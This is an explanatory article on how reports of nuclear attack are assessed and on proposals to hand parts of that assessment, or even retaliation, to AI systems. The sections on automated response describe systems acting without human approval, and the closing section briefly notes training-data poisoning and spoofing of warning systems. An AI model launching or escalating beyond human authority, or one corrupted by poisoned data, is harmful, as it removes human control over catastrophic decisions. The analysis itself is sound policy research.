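# Using AI to Assess Reports of Nuclear Attack: The Proposals and the Limits of Automated Threat Assessment

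## How is a report of nuclear attack judged today?

An attack report is a message from a warning system that someone appears to have launched missiles at a country. Attack assessment is the judgement of whether the report is true and, if so, how large the attack is and where it is heading. The result can be a false alarm, which indicates an attack when there is none, or a missed attack, in which real missiles go unreported or the people on watch dismiss them as an error.

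Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a government warns and commands its nuclear forces. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) ties the current interest in AI to this rebuilding. Some strategists, officials and engineers want AI to do part or all of the work of assessing reports of attack. Critics answer that the data are too uncertain and incomplete for anyone to rely on a machine. The procedure they are debating took shape during the Cold War, and outsiders know the American version best.

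### Two kinds of sensor

The first evidence of a launch is the heat of the missile's exhaust. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a long-range missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and infrared satellites detect the plume about a minute after lift-off. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed this timetable himself, and it has no official standing. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space and give infrared sensors little to detect, so later evidence comes from radar.

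A radar can't detect the objects until they climb above its horizon, which takes several minutes, but it can then measure their position and speed. Computers use these measurements to work out where the objects came from and where and when they will land. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the radars as of 2011, with stations in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Its source is a partly censored missile warning manual from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, and newer rules may have replaced the manual. Separate sensors in orbit detect nuclear explosions. A detection is firm evidence of an attack but comes too late to warn of the first explosion.

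The United States looks for confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar, a rule known as dual phenomenology. A natural event that looks like a rocket plume to a satellite, such as a reflection of the sun, should not appear on radar, which bounces radio waves off solid objects. How well this rule protects against false alarms depends on how independent the two sensors are. They can also disagree about a real event. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, Marsh (1985) noted that a satellite and a radar might place the same launch in different spots, so that the display showed two launches, and that four or five missiles surrounded by debris could look like thirty.

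### From plume to president

Marsh's thesis is also the most detailed public description of what happens to a signal after a sensor registers it. A "quick look" report flags a possible launch within the first 30 seconds. A fuller report follows over the next minute and a half, giving a probable launch point and direction. Software tries to merge reports from several satellites into one message, and about half a minute later the computers label the event a threat or no threat. Human operators watch every step and can reject the result.

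The message goes to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses attacks on North America. Staff there call the sensor sites to ask whether the sites' own screens show the same thing. Others check the object against the catalogue of things already in orbit, look for unusual solar activity, and ask intelligence officers for relevant information, such as whether a foreign test launch was due.

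Meanwhile the duty officers confer. Marsh described three levels of conference call. Any of four command posts could open a missile display conference to look at an odd signal. If the sensor sites confirmed the signal, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers, and bomber crews could be told to prepare for takeoff. A missile attack conference, which included the president, followed only if the commander reported high confidence, which required confirmation from more than one type of sensor.

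Almost all conferences stopped at the first level. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report between 43 and 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, and never more than two threat assessment conferences a year. They know of no missile attack conference in the United States at any time. Nobody has published comparable figures for recent years. Hayes writes that crews at the satellite control base in Colorado detect six to twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, and that in recent wars the daily number has run into the hundreds.

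Barrett and colleagues, quoting an earlier book by Blair, report that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts believed about the adversary's intentions. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. The intelligence worked much like a prior probability, an estimate of how likely an attack was before the sensor data came in. Under this rule, one faulty sensor during a tense week could produce a high-confidence report of attack. Blair's book also said that NORAD was so worried about sabotage that in a crisis it would have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

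An important difference between Blair's later timetable and Marsh's is that in Blair's the president is already looking at strike options before radar, the second kind of sensor, has reported anything. The warning teams must state their first confidence level (none, medium or high) four minutes after launch. If it is medium or high, officers contact the president between the fourth and ninth minutes, and by the tenth the head of Strategic Command has briefed the president on ways to retaliate. Radar confirmation arrives between the tenth and fifteenth minutes.

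### Why the minutes matter

A report of attack has to be judged quickly only because a president may want to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is reported and before the reported warheads arrive. Land-based missiles sit in silos at known positions, where an attack could destroy them, and they cannot be recalled after launch. Bombers can be recalled, and submarines at sea are much harder to hit, so the time pressure comes mainly from the vulnerability of the silos and of the command posts and communication lines that carry the launch order.

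Launch on warning has been an option since the first missile-warning radars, which gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and the infrared satellites of the early 1970s made it more workable, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A later Archive collection (2019) covers the Carter and Reagan years, when the policy entered US war plans. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US forces remain ready to launch promptly on warning if the president orders it. Official documents often use the term "launch under attack", which some authors treat as a synonym for launch on warning and others as a stricter policy. As early as 1985, Marsh complained that definitions varied with the source.

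The two timetables compare as follows, in minutes after launch.

| Step | Intercontinental missile (Blair) | Intercontinental missile (Marsh) | Submarine-launched missile (Marsh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Radar confirmation | 10–15 | 5.5–9.5 | 5.5–9.5 |
| NORAD commander's assessment complete | not given | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Last moment for a decision | 17 | 24–27 | 6–9 |
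| Impact | 27–30 | 30 | 12 |
| Time left for the president | about 7 | 14–21 | 0–3 |

The two columns differ for intercontinental missiles mostly in how much time they allow after the decision. Marsh allowed three to six minutes to launch the missiles. Blair allows ten, because the Pentagon has to check the president's identity and send the order, and the crews then have to authenticate it and fire in sequence. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection allows about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reach high altitude. Other estimates of the president's time to decide are also lower than Marsh's. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes". None of these figures is official, but the president probably has between a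 few minutes and ten to respond to a missile from Russia, with Marsh's higher figures as a theoretical ceiling.

Submarine-launched missiles leave the president barely any time to decide. No time is left if the radar is slow to confirm the attack, if the launch order takes six minutes to carry out, or if the submarine fires from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000.

In Marsh's timetable, the commander's assessment takes about 30 seconds, while the wait for radar takes three to seven minutes. In Blair's, reaching the president and getting advisers onto the call can take five minutes. A computer that assessed the data instantly would do little to shorten either delay, because the missile would still have to rise into the radar's view and people would still have to set up the call.

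People disagree about whether the United States should keep the option to launch on warning. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, recommended keeping it, arguing that it complicates an attacker's planning and that a president can always decline to fire. They also accepted that haste raises the risk of miscalculation, and they wanted forces and communications that could better survive an attack, so that waiting would be less risky. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, called anyone who promised a totally safe and reliable launch-on-warning posture a fool, as Sankaran (2019) recalls in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*.

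### Four tasks

The sequence contains four tasks, which arguments about "AI in early warning" often fail to distinguish. Detecting means picking a signal out of the background. Classifying means working out what produced it, such as a ballistic missile, a space launch, a known satellite or sunlight. Assessing means judging whether the country is under attack, by whom and on what scale. Deciding means choosing a response.

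Machines have done much of the detecting for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice back to a computer network of the late 1950s that combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters towards them. By 1985 the coastal radars that Marsh described were finding objects and starting to track them automatically. Classifying was also partly automatic by then, since computers assigned the initial label of threat or no threat.

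People still assess reports of nuclear attack. Agahi describes current American systems as semi-automated in detecting and tracking launches, with operators interpreting the data and assessing the threat. Under the 2011 manual, people also had a large role before that stage. For shorter-range missiles in regional conflicts, the staff of the Missile Warning Center were responsible for determining whether an event was real or false, and they took voice reports over a conference line as well as data. In peacetime, an operator had to take two separate actions before a missile report could go out.

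Only the president can decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Marsh stressed that the computers handling warning data had no connection with launching, which a completely different system controlled. In practice, though, assessing an attack and deciding how to respond are harder to separate. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who argued that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role to endorsing what the sensors have already reported. A president who has a high-confidence report and only a few minutes to act has little basis for disputing the assessment, so the person or system that produces it strongly influences the decision.

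### False alarms and missed attacks

Any detector needs a threshold. An infrared system set to report every bright spot that might conceivably be a rocket will catch faint and distant launches, but it will also report sunlight glinting off clouds. Raising the threshold removes the glints, along with some of the faint launches. Marsh described this in terms of statistical testing, where lowering the probability of one type of error raises the probability of the other. That is true for a given set of sensors and a given amount of time. Better sensors or a longer look can reduce both types of error, but the operator must still set a threshold. Strategic Command's manual describes the balance as adjustable and states that anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

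Dual phenomenology removes many false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. But an attack that only one sensor registers may not count as confirmed, and confirmation has to wait for the slower sensor. For a submarine-launched missile, that wait can take more than half the flight time.

The American military weighs speed against accuracy differently for different purposes. For strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, the manual calls for information that is timely, accurate and "unambiguous". Hayes finds this unrealistic, because real warning data are usually degraded in some way. For warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, where troops need to take cover at once, commanders put speed first and accept more false reports. The two networks are formally distinct but share satellites and ground stations. In a crisis, a site commander in the regional network may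 drop the two-action rule and let a single action release a report. Together with the extra weight that intelligence carries when tension is high, this makes false alarms more likely when leaders would be readiest to believe them.

### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other two large nuclear powers. Russia also uses satellites and radars, and outsiders know about its procedure largely through the work of the independent analyst Pavel Podvig. As Barrett and colleagues summarise it, satellite data matter less once Russian forces go on high alert, and the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though this requires somewhat stricter criteria and longer tracking. They rate Russia's 1995 alert over a Norwegian research rocket as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference, which the United States has never held. Their best guess is that Russian leaders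 would have 11 to 16 minutes against intercontinental missiles, depending on launch policy, and effectively no time against missiles from nearby submarines.

McDonnell and colleagues found that Russian military writers insist on keeping humans involved in nuclear operations, but that questions remain about Perimetr, a system for ensuring retaliation that reportedly allows some automated operation. Even less is known about China. The US Defense Department has said for several years that China is building warning satellites and large radars and moving towards launch on warning, but how Chinese officers would judge an attack report, and how much time they would have, remain secret.

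## Who proposes to give the assessment to AI, and why?

Most proposals would give AI only one step in the sequence that runs from detecting a missile's plume to informing the president. Hardly anyone wants a machine to replace the whole sequence. The proposals differ in how much judgement they take away from people. A program could filter sensor data before an operator looks at it, score how credible a report is, or recommend an assessment to a commander or a president. In the most extreme case, it could act on its own assessment without waiting for human approval. Filters and scoring systems are already funded and scheduled. Recommended assessments are mostly something former officials talk about, and two American writers account for much of the debate about machines that act alone.

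### Filtering the sensor data

The best-documented filter is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defence company Northrop Grumman has been developing for the US Space Force. A track is a series of detections that the warning computers treat as one moving object. Many tracks are spurious, but operators still have to look at them. According to an official account, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The project won $3 million in an internal competition for ideas and had a total budget of $5.4 million.

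The software analyses tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that detect missile plumes. It uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to label the track real or false as the data arrive. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real event. Sodders does not say how many real events were in the sample, and the result is less reassuring if there were few.

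The other figures also need care. A total of 6,500 events a month and a ratio of 1,200 to one imply about five real launches a month, but the crews Hayes described detect six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift, so the figures must be based on different counts. A false track is also much less serious than a mistaken report of attack. Operators reject almost all false tracks long before a general hears of them, so cutting false tracks by 80% might reduce mistaken reports by much less. The few errors that get through are the ones that most resemble missiles, and those are probably the hardest for the software to catch as well.

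It is also unclear whether operators would see the tracks that the software rejects. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, said in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that the system would flag a doubtful track and still present it to the operator, who would decide. He said he had never heard of anyone replacing the human. The Space Force, however, describes the aim as reducing the false events that reach operators. That would be a different product, because operators can overrule a "probably false" label but not a rejection they never see. A filter that hides tracks takes over part of the assessment, since it alone decides every case in which it finds nothing.

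The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that the ground stations would start using it that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop seems to have announced that this happened. In September 2025 the warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software under the FORGE programme. Space Operations Command says the new software makes warning faster and more accurate, but it is not clear whether it includes the false-track filter.

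### Scoring a report

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine many kinds of data and rate its confidence in the result, whereas Northrop's filter sorts one kind of data into real and false. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to submit proposals. The software would take in live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports. It should then distinguish objects that fly close together, attribute an event to a particular actor or weapon, and issue alerts with a confidence score, the reasoning behind the score and the origin of the data. Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two.

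The Defense Innovation Unit wants these alerts to support three kinds of workflow. With an analyst in the loop, a person must approve each step. With a human on the loop, the process continues unless a person intervenes. In "automated workflows", other machines act on the alert directly, through data links that the software must also provide. Depending on how commanders configure it, the same product could advise an analyst in one command post and trigger the next step automatically in another.

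The project description covers space and missile threats generally and does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) relates the project to missile defence, where crews have too few interceptors and must decide quickly when and where to use them. A wrong alert may waste an expensive interceptor. The project is still relevant to nuclear warning because the regional and strategic networks share satellites and ground stations. The winning company could also move from a prototype to a much larger production contract without further competition.

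A confidence score of 95% may mean that an object is very probably a ballistic missile of a certain type, or that the country is very probably under attack. The capabilities the unit lists (detection, classification and attribution) mainly concern the first of these. An attack assessment also requires judgement about scale, targets and intent, and the unit's interest in "predictive threat behaviors" suggests that it would like software to provide some of that judgement too.

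### Recommending an assessment

Two former American officials discussed a more ambitious role for AI in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, suggested that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) could combine intelligence and military information faster than people can and "maybe more accurately". The president would then have a fuller picture and more time to choose between striking back at once, riding out the attack and doing something else. Vaddi also imagined a system that recommends options, for example by identifying targets that other weapons have already destroyed. He expected AI to introduce new kinds of failure as well.

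His fellow guest Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, argued more categorically that AI has to be present throughout NC3 and will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and detection. He said that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president, and that people who summarize this position as "no AI in NC3" get it badly wrong. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, whose work McGuire drew on, also recommended restricting AI's role in that decision. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the joint declaration by the United States and China on human control likewise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

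If the limit applies only to the decision, a machine may do the assessing. But the standard vocabulary does not clearly separate assessment from decision-making. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions of nuclear command and control: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The word "assessment" appears in the definitions of both situation monitoring, where it concerns information about forces and events, and decision-making, where it concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Software that produced the message "high confidence, large attack, aimed at the silos" could fall under either function. A president with seven minutes left to decide would also have trouble treating that message as only information.

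### Acting without a person

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They argued that failing to detect or assess an attack, or losing any time to decide on a response, undermines deterrence, and that the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes their description of a system that "detects, decides, and directs", using responses that leaders have chosen in advance. Such a system would take in warning data and issue orders to the nuclear forces.

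Their title refers to Perimetr, a Soviet system that worked rather differently. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Perimetr used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check whether a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory. If one had, the system tested the communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimetr waited for explosions, so it never had to assess whether a report of incoming missiles was true, and a person still made the final decision. An automatic system that acted on satellite and radar warnings would have to make a much harder assessment, with no officer to make the final decision.

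The two Americans are less clear about which of these they want than their title suggests. One reply in War on the Rocks took their aim to be guaranteed retaliation after a sneak attack, which a system that waits for explosions could also provide. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered the mostly hostile response by calling the title a provocation and the argument "far more nuanced". About five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, the pair asked whether a president could make a timely and accurate decision in the minutes after "a launch detection or nuclear detonation", and answered that nobody knows. They now described their original idea as an AI-enabled command system that would partly address this worry, a description that also fits a system that only advises. They argued that the need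 had grown, citing China's expanding arsenal, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and nuclear threats, and North Korea's build-up.

### Less time, more data

Lowther and McGiffin base their case mainly on what they call attack-time compression. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could all leave a government less time to respond. Their article came out two weeks after the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had barred Washington and Moscow from keeping ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When based near their targets, such missiles arrive well within the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads, so ground radars detect them later, which delays confirmation and leaves less time to respond.

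Vaddi is right that a few extra minutes would be valuable, but software can save time only on analysis, and in the timetables of Marsh and Blair most of the delay lies elsewhere. If a missile would arrive before anyone could reach the president, a faster assessment gains nothing unless the machine is also authorized to launch, which goes beyond assessment. The same problem is also an argument for the more survivable forces that Chambers and colleagues recommended. Lin (2025) argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that one cannot judge the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command apart from a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements.

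The volume of data is a stronger argument for using machines, at least in the early stages. Stengel told Defense News that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Wars and new satellites add to the load. The average of 6,500 events a month, or about nine an hour, is not overwhelming, and an 80% cut would leave fewer than two an hour. But events arrive in clusters. The Defense Innovation Unit expects its software to handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, which is more than 150 times as much and more than any crew could read.

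However, a large volume of data is a stronger reason to automate detection and classification than to automate the later judgment, when a commander must believe or reject a single report. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the peer-reviewed version of their study, add that processing information faster is less useful against a country with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

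### Steadier judgement and fewer false alarms

A machine does not get tired on a night shift, fear for its family or expect an attack because of what is in the news. People under severe time pressure may also be unable to do calculations that a computer finishes at once. Schwartz and Horowitz include this point in the optimists' case for automation. These differences favour machine assessment. Automation seems at first to reduce the influence of expectation in particular, because a program that used only sensor data would not become more ready to report an attack in a tense week, as NORAD could under its old rule.

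But people's expectations can also bias a machine through its data. Schwartz and Horowitz report that VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, gave biased results because officials selected information for it that tended to confirm what they already believed. The Synthesis Engine would take in classified intelligence reports along with the radar feeds. Its designers would have to decide how far an analyst's suspicion should raise the score of an ambiguous track, the same problem NORAD's staff had with their rule of two signs out of three.

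A machine's lack of fear is a less clear advantage. Fear can make an officer too quick to believe a warning, but it can also make him check again before passing it on. Someone who wants retaliation to be certain would value the machine's indifference. Schwartz and Horowitz quote another scholar's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". That may be a reason to let a machine launch, but it does not affect whether the machine can tell a missile from a reflection.

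The most direct argument for machine assessment is that it could be more accurate. Better processing could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, instead of reducing one by increasing the other. Several of the scholars whom Schwartz and Horowitz class as optimists about AI in early warning hold this view, and nearly all of them still want people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two views are consistent because, although an automatic launch system would need accurate assessments, accuracy is not a reason to remove the person who receives them.

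So far, the public evidence for greater accuracy concerns tracks. Northrop's result would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real event, if the Space Force's ratio holds. On the other side, DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a US military press release, reports that one young operator beat an automated task in her mobile warning system "100% of the time", with faster and more accurate reports of missile events. This is weak evidence, because the release praises a single soldier and doesn't state how many trials she had or what the task was. But it suggests that some of the automation already in use is worse than a good operator, even in speed, where machines should have the clearest advantage.

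### More certain retaliation

The remaining argument is that automatic retaliation would deter an attack. A country that expects it cannot hope to escape retaliation by killing the other side's leaders in a surprise attack, or because those leaders lose their nerve. A War on the Rocks essay traces the reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an adversary's actions by a known rule. The more automatic the response, the less the adversary gains by testing the other side's will. The box deters only if the adversary knows about it and believes it is switched on.

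Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of this reasoning on British respondents, although in their scenario an aggressor makes the automated threat. Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the 2025 version of the study, respondents read a vague warning and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Half of the public sample read that Putin kept the final decision, while the other half read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join military action that crossed Putin's line.

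Making the threat explicit had a clear effect whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapons. The share of the first sample who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The researchers then ran a second survey with milder wording, which left out the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. In a third survey, they showed Members of Parliament both kinds of explicit threat in random order. The table shows how much automation changed the results compared with the same explicit threat under Putin's control.

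| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

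As Schwartz and Horowitz note, the results are somewhat inconsistent. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs, yet it made MPs less willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which a real government would have difficulty establishing.

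The experiment gives Lowther and McGiffin's case indirect support at best. They want to deter a surprise nuclear attack on the United States, while the experiment was about escaping the consequences of an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are no reason to adopt such systems, though the findings do show why a leader might be tempted to.

The experiment also suggests that the deterrence argument does not require the machine to be accurate. Members of the public saw the automated threat as both more credible and more likely to be carried out by accident, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident may itself persuade the target to back down. A system prone to false alarms would be useless to a commander who wanted to know whether missiles were coming, but it might still frighten an opponent. The argument for making retaliation certain therefore supports only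 automated launch, and gives no reason to think that a machine would assess an attack report well.

### The pace of adoption

In a June 2026 War on the Rocks interview, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the use of AI in nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 against cyberattack. But the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The interest in nuclear uses is also recent. McGuire recalled in ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found it strange when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions.

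There is even less information about other countries. Some media outlets claim that Russia has added AI to Perimetr, according to the War on the Rocks essay on Schelling's black box, but the claim is hard to verify and Moscow might have reasons to encourage it.

Companies are much more active in conventional missile defence. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to bring AI into air and missile defence, and that BAE has teamed up with Scale AI for a similar purpose. These companies can cite real wars, with frequent launches and overworked crews, as a reason to buy their products, and can test them there. If AI takes over more of the work in strategic warning during the next few years, it will probably do so through a filter or alerting tool that regional crews already use and that runs on equipment shared by the regional and strategic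 networks.

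## What is missing from the data?

The German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann object to automated assessment because they consider the data behind an alarm vague, uncertain and incomplete. Bläsius has studied early warning and accidental nuclear war since 1983, and Siekmann helped to build up AI research in Germany. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021), they argue that neither people nor machines can assess such data without error in a few minutes. They accept that computers have to do some of the work, since people could not classify fast-moving objects and calculate their speed, height and direction in time.

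They call launch on warning unacceptable in principle, no matter who or what assesses the warning, and say that AI cannot fix it. They don't claim that people would do better, so their argument is a reason to give up launch on warning but not yet a reason to prefer an officer's judgement to a program's.

### Uncertain, vague and incomplete

Bläsius and Siekmann define each of the three words separately, using everyday examples. An uncertain rule has exceptions. For example, the owner of a car is usually the person using it, but sometimes the owner's child has borrowed it. The rule that a hot, bright spot over a missile field is a rocket also has exceptions. Sunlight and moonlight have misled warning systems, and radars have picked up flocks of birds.

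A vague statement has no sharp boundary. For example, "heavy cars use a lot of fuel" is vague because no exact weight makes a car heavy, so weighing a car to the gram would not settle whether it counts as heavy. Descriptions of brightness and size in sensor data have the same problem. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* describes a continuous spectrum between "does not apply" and "applies".

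This is the weakest part of the argument when applied to brightness, because a program can use the measured value without deciding whether it counts as bright. Vagueness matters more in the categories that the program reports. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet warning system graded its alarms with labels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Since 2024, Russia's nuclear doctrine has also referred to reliable data on a "massive launch" of air and space weapons. Sensors can't measure where a group ends and a massive launch begins, so officials have to set that threshold in advance, and the response to a medium-sized attack may depend on where they set it.

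When data are incomplete, people or programs fill the gap by assuming what is typical. They assume that a particular bird can fly because birds typically can, which is wrong if the bird is an ostrich. In early warning, the gap is often a missing signal. If the radar shows nothing, there may be no missile, the missile may still be below the horizon, or someone may be jamming the radar. Bläsius and Siekmann point out that wrong assumptions often lead to contradictions, which a program can detect and try to resolve. Without a contradiction, the program cannot detect that its conclusion is false. During the first minutes after a satellite alarm, an empty radar screen is consistent with both a real attack and a false alarm.

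### What working sensors cannot settle

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how engineers designed the older American satellites of the Defense Support Program to keep sunlight from looking like a rocket. The sensors respond only to narrow infrared bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from a low cloud crosses the lower atmosphere twice, so little of it in those bands reaches the satellite. But the same absorption also prevents the satellite from detecting a rocket until the rocket has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres.

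The satellite then filters out the slowly changing background and transmits every signal above a threshold. It scans the Earth every ten seconds, so computers can compare each one-kilometre square with the same square ten seconds before and after. In that time a missile has usually moved to another square, while most natural signals have barely moved.

Clouds can make both safeguards fail. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported American missiles that did not exist. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Russia, the cause was probably sunlight reflected from high clouds, which probably lay over a missile base in the northern United States, above most of the absorbing air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite, so that the clouds acted as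 mirrors and sent many times more light towards the sensor.

A natural event might even look like a moving missile. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), Forden imagined a storm front crossing the edge of the Earth's disc at an angle, with the sun lighting up one thundercloud after another. He thought this kind of coincidence was less likely to pass for a missile on newer satellites, which he guessed took an image at least once a second, because a false track would have to match at many more points. He still advised against relying on this alone.

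Even when a bright spot is a missile, the sensors may not reveal what it carries. China's DF-26 can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead more than 2,500 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that an adversary might mistake a conventional DF-26 in flight for a nuclear one and respond at once, or might wait until it exploded to find out. A nuclear missile could also be mistaken for a conventional one. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, finds that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart. A classifier could correctly identify a missile's type and path and still have no evidence about its warhead.

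The target is also uncertain at first. Where a ballistic missile lands depends on when its engines stop, so a satellite tracking it while they burn can give only a rough estimate. Radar can later refine the estimate for a warhead that coasts, but a weapon that manoeuvres can change course after radar has tracked it.

A missile's plume and radar echo don't show who ordered the launch or why. Podvig reports that Soviet designers required an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. He adds that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident. An assessment that was correct in every physical detail could still have left open the most important question for them, whether the attack was deliberate.

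### Outages and deception

A country in a crisis can't count on its sensors working or being free from tampering. RAND, an American research institute, describes a scenario in which Russia loses a warning satellite. Two months later, another satellite detects flares near missile fields in the northern United States. No other Russian satellite can view the area at that moment, and the one in position can't immediately tell whether the flares come from missile launches, burning oil or gas facilities, or sunlit clouds.

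The scenario has some basis in history. In 2000, Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's radar and satellite networks were breaking down. Russia has built new satellites since then, but outsiders disagree about how good they are. Podvig and Postol, who both co-wrote the 2000 warning, took opposite sides in Washington Monthly's *Russia's antiquated nuclear warning system jeopardizes us all* (2022).

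An outage can also look like evidence of attack. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several warning sensors because of a technical fault or an attack on them. Software that wrongly flagged the silence as a probable attack could push a leader towards escalation. People can make the same inference, as NORAD was reportedly ready to do during the Cold War if a sensor failed without explanation. Software would make the inference faster, and if several command posts used the same program, it would do so in all of them at once.

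An adversary can also interfere with the data deliberately. Jamming hides real objects, while spoofing feeds a sensor or computer a signal that imitates something else. Bläsius and Siekmann cite Kalaetron Attack, an electronic warfare system meant to prevent enemy air defences from detecting an attacker, and conclude that nobody can guarantee that several independent sources will be available to check an alarm. The example illustrates the principle but is weaker evidence of a present danger, because missile-warning radars differ from air-defence radars. bidt adds that intruders could feed false data into a warning system, or use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses the alarm.

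New software may make intrusion easier. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, notes that military contractors use commercial hardware and software that hackers can buy and examine, and that each added function gives hackers another possible way in. An intruder can also attack a learning system without touching the live data. McDonnell and colleagues warn that an adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system later misjudges a particular kind of event.

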